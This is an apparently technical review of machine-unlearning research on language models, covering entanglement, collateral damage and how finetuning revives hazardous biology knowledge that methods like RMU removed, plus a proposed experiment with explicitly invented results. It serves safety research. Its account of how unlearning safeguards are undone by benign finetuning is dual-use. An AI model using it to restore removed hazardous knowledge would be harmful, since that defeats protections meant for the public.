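In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt kept the data fixed and varied the model. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget set was biology, about 3.7% of the tokens. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an "adjacent" set, and everything else was the retain set.

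They controlled entanglement with selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed as a way of removing knowledge. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for one domain. Wybitul and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. Training then treats articles in three ways:

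1. On a biology article, the model makes its predictions as usual, but the training code sets the gradients of all the unreserved weights to zero. Only the reserved weights learn from the article.
2. On a random 10% of the other articles, the code switches off the reserved weights while the model makes its predictions. The unreserved weights learn to do without them.
3. On the remaining 90%, training is normal and can change all the weights.

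After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero, which removes much of the model's knowledge of biology. Wybitul and colleagues skipped this step because they wanted models that knew biology but differed in how separately they stored it. They trained six models, applying masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps.

They avoided scattering the masked steps through training because even a few would have separated the domains substantially. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in biology, they also absorb biology from unmasked text. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with some weights reserved for Spanish, and saw in its gradients that unlabelled Spanish text still changed mostly the reserved weights.

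To check that the six models differed, Wybitul and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations over each passage and computed the entanglement score of Zhao and colleagues. They also used two measures that compare the whole distributions of activations, because the entanglement score uses only averages and spreads. By all three measures, biology was more separate in models trained with more masking. The biggest change was between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models fall into two groups. The adjacent and retain sets also moved apart, though three to four times less. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that the reserved weights had absorbed some biology from the adjacent articles.

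### The cost of unlearning in the six models

Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to every model. The first was RMU, and the second was gradient ascent, weighted toward the tokens the model predicted most confidently, with a retain term. The third, proposed by Siddiqui and colleagues, trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. They made all comparisons at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which lowers the probability of a typical token to about 67% of its original value.

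At that point, the ordinary model had lost about 4 times as much performance on the retain set as the most separated models under gradient ascent and RMU, and 1.3 times as much under the distance method. The 1.3 is uncertain because the error ranges overlap. Under RMU, however, the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones. On the adjacent articles, which none of the methods tried to protect, the ordinary model again lost about 4 times as much as the separated models under gradient ascent, but the models showed no clear order under RMU.

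The six models learned from the same articles, so the inferential links between facts were the same in all of them. The differences in collateral damage must therefore come from how the models stored and processed the facts, which makes this the best evidence so far that shared structure in the original model causes such damage. Wybitul and colleagues caution that masking may have changed properties besides entanglement. Localization is an obvious candidate, since masking works by concentrating biology knowledge in a small set of weights. The researchers also measured entanglement only in final-layer activations, not in shared parameters or aligned gradients.

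Wybitul and colleagues measured collateral damage but did not finetune the models after unlearning, so the experiment does not measure revival. The linear model suggests how the two might be related. In case 1, unlearning damages the benign score by $\cos t$ and the recovered fraction is $\cos^2 t$, so a quarter of the damage would mean a sixteenth of the revival. If the loss on benign text grows with the square of the damage, as it does near a minimum, a loss 4 times smaller means half the damage and a quarter of the revival.

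But this relation between damage and revival assumes one kind of edit, and it fails when comparing different methods. RMU raised the loss on the retain set about a hundred times less than the distance method did, so it would be among the most durable methods if low damage always meant low revival. Yet in other studies, finetuning on ten biology samples or on school mathematics reversed about 92% of RMU's effect. It is therefore still unknown whether more separated models would show smaller revivals.

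Shilov and colleagues did finetune their models, but on biology text from the forget set. After they zeroed a model's reserved weights, it needed 92 million tokens to regain the biology performance of an ordinary model, while a model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million. Models trained from scratch on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million, so zeroing the reserved weights seems to have left about as little of the knowledge as filtering did. This does not show that RMU would withstand more finetuning in a model whose hazardous and benign knowledge were more separated, because zeroing weights and RMU are different edits.

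### Connected facts and what survives unlearning

Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, examined whether a fact's connections to other facts predict whether it survives unlearning. They measured these connections in source texts, without looking inside the models. For the Harry Potter novels, they built a graph of 1,296 characters, places and other entities, with links between those that appear in the same chapters. For US senators from 2000 to 2010, they built a similar graph of 1,550 entities from Wikipedia articles. The entanglement score that best predicted their results was

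$$\sum_n \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)},$$

where $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt names entity $n$ and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links from that entity to the nearest central figure. A prompt that names one central figure and one minor character two links away scores $1 + 0.85^2 = 1.72$.

They tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters on 1,200 prompts per subject. Before unlearning, the models answered prompts with higher scores correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. The first unlearning method, which trained the models to give generic answers, weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. The second, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, reversed them, to between −0.14 and −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that the first method leaves the stored facts intact, whereas gradient ascent does the most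 damage to well-connected facts because it repeatedly changes the weights those facts share with the rest of the forget set.

To test for causation, they rewrote prompts to name more or fewer entities while asking the same question. When prompts named more entities, the rate of correct answers rose from 0.11 to 0.69 after the first method but fell from 0.13 to 0.04 after gradient ascent. When prompts named fewer, the rate fell from 0.74 to 0.12 after the first method and rose from 0.37 to 0.62 after gradient ascent.

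These are large effects, but rewriting a prompt doesn't change the model, and each extra name may be a clue to the answer. Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the reversal. Phrasing a question as a request from someone in authority raised its entanglement score, so it should have led to fewer correct answers after gradient ascent. Instead, the share of correct answers was 5 to 17 percentage points higher with this phrasing, in all four models and both subjects.

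The study is also only indirectly relevant to step 4. Shah and colleagues measured connections among facts in the forgotten subject, not between forgotten and benign knowledge, and they did not finetune the models after unlearning. Still, their results are another sign that the effect of entanglement depends on how the unlearning method changes the model.

### Tracing a revival to particular parameters

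In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi swapped parameters to trace how forgotten facts return in knowledge-graph embeddings. They replaced one group of parameters in the unlearned model with its values after the benign update. If this hybrid recovers the forgotten facts as well as the fully updated model does, the recovery must come through that group. The table shows the rise in mean reciprocal rank on forgotten facts in one of their graphs.

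| Model | Full update | Entity rows of forgotten facts only | Relation rows only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphDPO | 0.0875 | 0.0845 | 0.0012 |
| ZeroFisher | 0.0632 | 0.0635 | 0.0034 |
| The paper's own method | 0.0580 | 0.0553 | 0.0002 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.0381 | 0.0400 | 0.0036 |

The entity rows alone reproduced 95% to 105% of the rise. The figure can exceed 100% because each hybrid swaps only one group, and the effects of different groups need not sum to 100%. Forgetting where a person lives probably requires changing the rows for the person and the city, which also makes the model worse at other facts about them. Later training on those other facts would then move the rows back and restore the forgotten fact.

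This kind of sharing occurs even when the update includes no old facts. When Fazel and colleagues updated the models only on 6,000 true facts that no model had seen before, GraphDPO still showed 68% of its usual leakage and ZeroFisher showed 79%.

The experiment shows that the entity rows mattered far more than the relation rows, but it does not locate the recovery much more precisely than that. A fact's score depends on only two entity rows and one relation row, so the recovery could hardly have come from anywhere else. The forgotten facts also involved 11,412 of the graph's 14,541 entities. The retrained model, which had no forgotten facts to recover, gained through its entity rows too. Shared parameters can therefore carry new inferences as well as stored knowledge, and locating a revival does not show whether it came from inference or from stored knowledge.

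Swapping parameters would be more informative in a language model, where the design constrains the outcome less. RMU changes only three layers, so a researcher could finetune an RMU model on benign text, then copy only the finetuned versions of those three layers into the original unlearned model. If that reproduced the revival, the finetuning had probably undone the edit directly. If it didn't, changes in the other layers must have contributed.

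Tracing a revival to shared parameters also does not show which hazardous facts a given benign text will revive. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng and colleagues trained an unlearned image classifier on retained images closely related to the forgotten ones. They adjusted each training step to leave the average loss on the forgotten images unchanged, to a first approximation. Accuracy on those images rose anyway. The loss fell on forgotten images that resembled the retained ones and rose on the others, which kept the average steady.

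Similarly, the tangent kernel between a benign text and a set of hazardous questions could average zero even if training on the text strongly improved some answers and worsened others. Researchers who use gradient alignment to measure entanglement should therefore compute it for each question separately. Cheng and colleagues' result doesn't show how much of the rise came from stored knowledge. The forgotten images belong to the same broad category as the retained images, so a classifier that had never seen the forgotten ones might also label some of them correctly.

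### Measuring what the edit shares with benign text

Chen and colleagues developed a measure that predicts recovery without any finetuning. For each weight $W_{ij}$, let $x_j^F$ and $x_j^R$ be the sizes of the input activations that the forget and retain texts produce. The weight's relative importance for the forget text is

$$\mathcal{F}_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^F}{x_j^R + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Its relative importance for the retain text, $\mathcal{R}_{ij}$, is the same expression with the two activations exchanged. If $D$ is the squared change that unlearning made to each weight, the measure is

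$$\cos(\mathcal{F}, D) - \cos(\mathcal{R}, D).$$

The measure is high when unlearning has mostly changed weights that matter more for the forget text than for the retain text. Across 30 unlearned models that were then finetuned on both forget and retain data, its rank correlation with the rise in forgotten knowledge was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for the distance between the original and unlearned weights. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all scored below 0.01 although they differed greatly in how much knowledge returned, so the measure is mainly useful for distinguishing selective edits such as pruning from edits spread over many weights.

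The measure can take very different values for two edits to the same model, so it describes the edit rather than entanglement in the original model. Its success suggests that studies of entanglement should record where unlearning changed the weights. Otherwise, a difference between two edits could be mistaken for a difference between two models.

### Repeating a pair of names

The name-pair experiment in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* comes closest to varying the strength of an association and measuring how much unlearned knowledge finetuning revives. Hu and colleagues varied the association between "Anthony" and "Mark" by repeating the pair one to seven times in the lists of names that Llama-2-7B memorised and then unlearned. Before finetuning, the model never produced the pair on the test prompts.

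They cut each forgotten list off at "Anthony" in the finetuning text, so the model never saw "Mark". They then tested it on 100 new lists that ended in "Anthony" and counted how often the model continued with "Mark".

| Repetitions of the pair | After 7 steps | After 12 steps | After 17 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 23% |
| 5 | 2% | 17% | 97% |
| 7 | 8% | 48% | 100% |

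After 17 steps, recovery rose with the number of repetitions, from 0% with one to 100% with seven. Hu and colleagues explain that unlearning makes every token in a forgotten list less likely but does not remove the associations between tokens. As finetuning made "Anthony" more likely, "Mark" became more likely too, although it wasn't in the finetuning text.

The finetuning text came from the forget set, so this was not a retain-only test. The experiment shows that relearning one part of a forgotten list can bring back another part, more readily when the two are strongly associated. Ordinary biology text may have no comparable association with hazardous facts.

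Varying the number of repetitions may also have changed things other than the association. A pair that appears seven times is better memorised and may be harder to unlearn. A score of 0% before finetuning could hide this if the model was only just short of producing the pair. With one repetition, even the original model might not have produced the pair on new lists. A cleaner experiment would include "Mark" the same number of times in every dataset, vary only how often it followed "Anthony", and test the original model on the same lists.

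### A combined experiment

A direct test of step 4 needs an unlearned model and a reference model that never saw the forget data. The researcher finetunes one copy of each on text from the same domain as the hazard, and another copy of each on text from a different domain. The two texts should match in form and length, and all copies should be trained for the same number of steps. Form matters because, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* argues, similar syntax can cause a revival that looks like an effect of subject matter. It would also help to choose texts on which the original model has about the same loss, since higher loss produces larger gradients.

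Here are invented results for such an experiment, as rises in the hazardous score in percentage points:

| Model | Same-domain text | Other-domain text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Reference | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The part of the revival that is specific to the domain is

$$(25 - 15) - (3 - 1) = 8.$$

The 15 points gained from other-domain text account for the effects of matched training on any subject, such as repairing fluency, practising the test format or undoing a fragile edit. Subtracting them leaves 10 points. The reference model gained 2 points more from same-domain text than from other-domain text. It had nothing to recover, so it must have learned or inferred the extra answers, and subtracting those 2 points leaves 8.

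Both copies of a model start from the same point, so the scores before finetuning cancel out. The result is the same whether one uses the level gap or the excess rise, even if unlearning lowered the score too far. If the test is WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, each score has a standard error of up to 1.4 points. With four independent scores, the 8 points would have a margin of error of about 5.5. Giving every model the same questions should reduce this margin somewhat. The finetuning must be short enough that neither text restores the full score.

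Chen and colleagues ran half of this experiment on TOFU. They finetuned both unlearned models and a reference model that had learned only the retain set, using retain data alone. The figures below, for Llama-3.2-1B, show how readily each model reproduced the forgotten answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before finetuning | After retain-only finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.064 | 0.063 |
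| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 |

The reference model gained nothing, so the unlearned models did not learn the answers from the retain data. But the table includes no comparison with matched text from another domain, so it does not show whether the retain data worked because it was about similar authors. Finetuning also raised the gradient-ascent model's general performance from 0.199 to 0.598, and text on any subject might have produced much of that gain.

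Even a reliable 8 points would not establish step 4, because a block triggered by biology could also produce them. Finetuning on biology would weaken such a block faster than finetuning on other text would. The reference model has no block, so subtracting its results would not remove this effect.

Models with graded entanglement would help here. The researcher would repeat the experiment on each one, with the same unlearning method and the same amount of forgetting. If the domain-specific rise was about 8 points in all of them, its size would not depend on how much structure the domains shared in the original model, and the unlearning method would be the more likely cause. If the rise shrank steadily as entanglement decreased, say from 8 points in the most entangled model to 1 in the least, shared structure would be at least part of the explanation.

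If the rise shrinks, the hazardous facts might share structure with benign facts, or the block might be unable to distinguish the two kinds of text in a more entangled model. A researcher could test these explanations by varying the block within a single model. Dang and colleagues made RMU's block less sensitive to ordinary text by adding noise during unlearning, without changing the original model. If the domain-specific rise disappeared with the less sensitive block, the earlier rise was probably due to the block and not to shared structure.

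Much of the material for a first version already exists. The experiment could unlearn biology from the six models of Wybitul and colleagues, and the finetuning texts could be Wikipedia articles on medicine and on history, which are similar in form. To decide when to stop unlearning, they also trained a model on Wikipedia without the biology articles. This model could serve as a reference. Ideally, each level of masking would have its own reference model, since masking may itself affect how well a model learns from new text.

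Models this small would probably score near chance on WMDP, so the experiment would have to measure loss on biology articles held out from training. The six models also differ in how separately they store biology as a whole, not hazardous biology. Testing hazardous knowledge would require larger models with weights reserved for the hazardous corpus. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiments, masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%, so most of the compute would go to pretraining several models.
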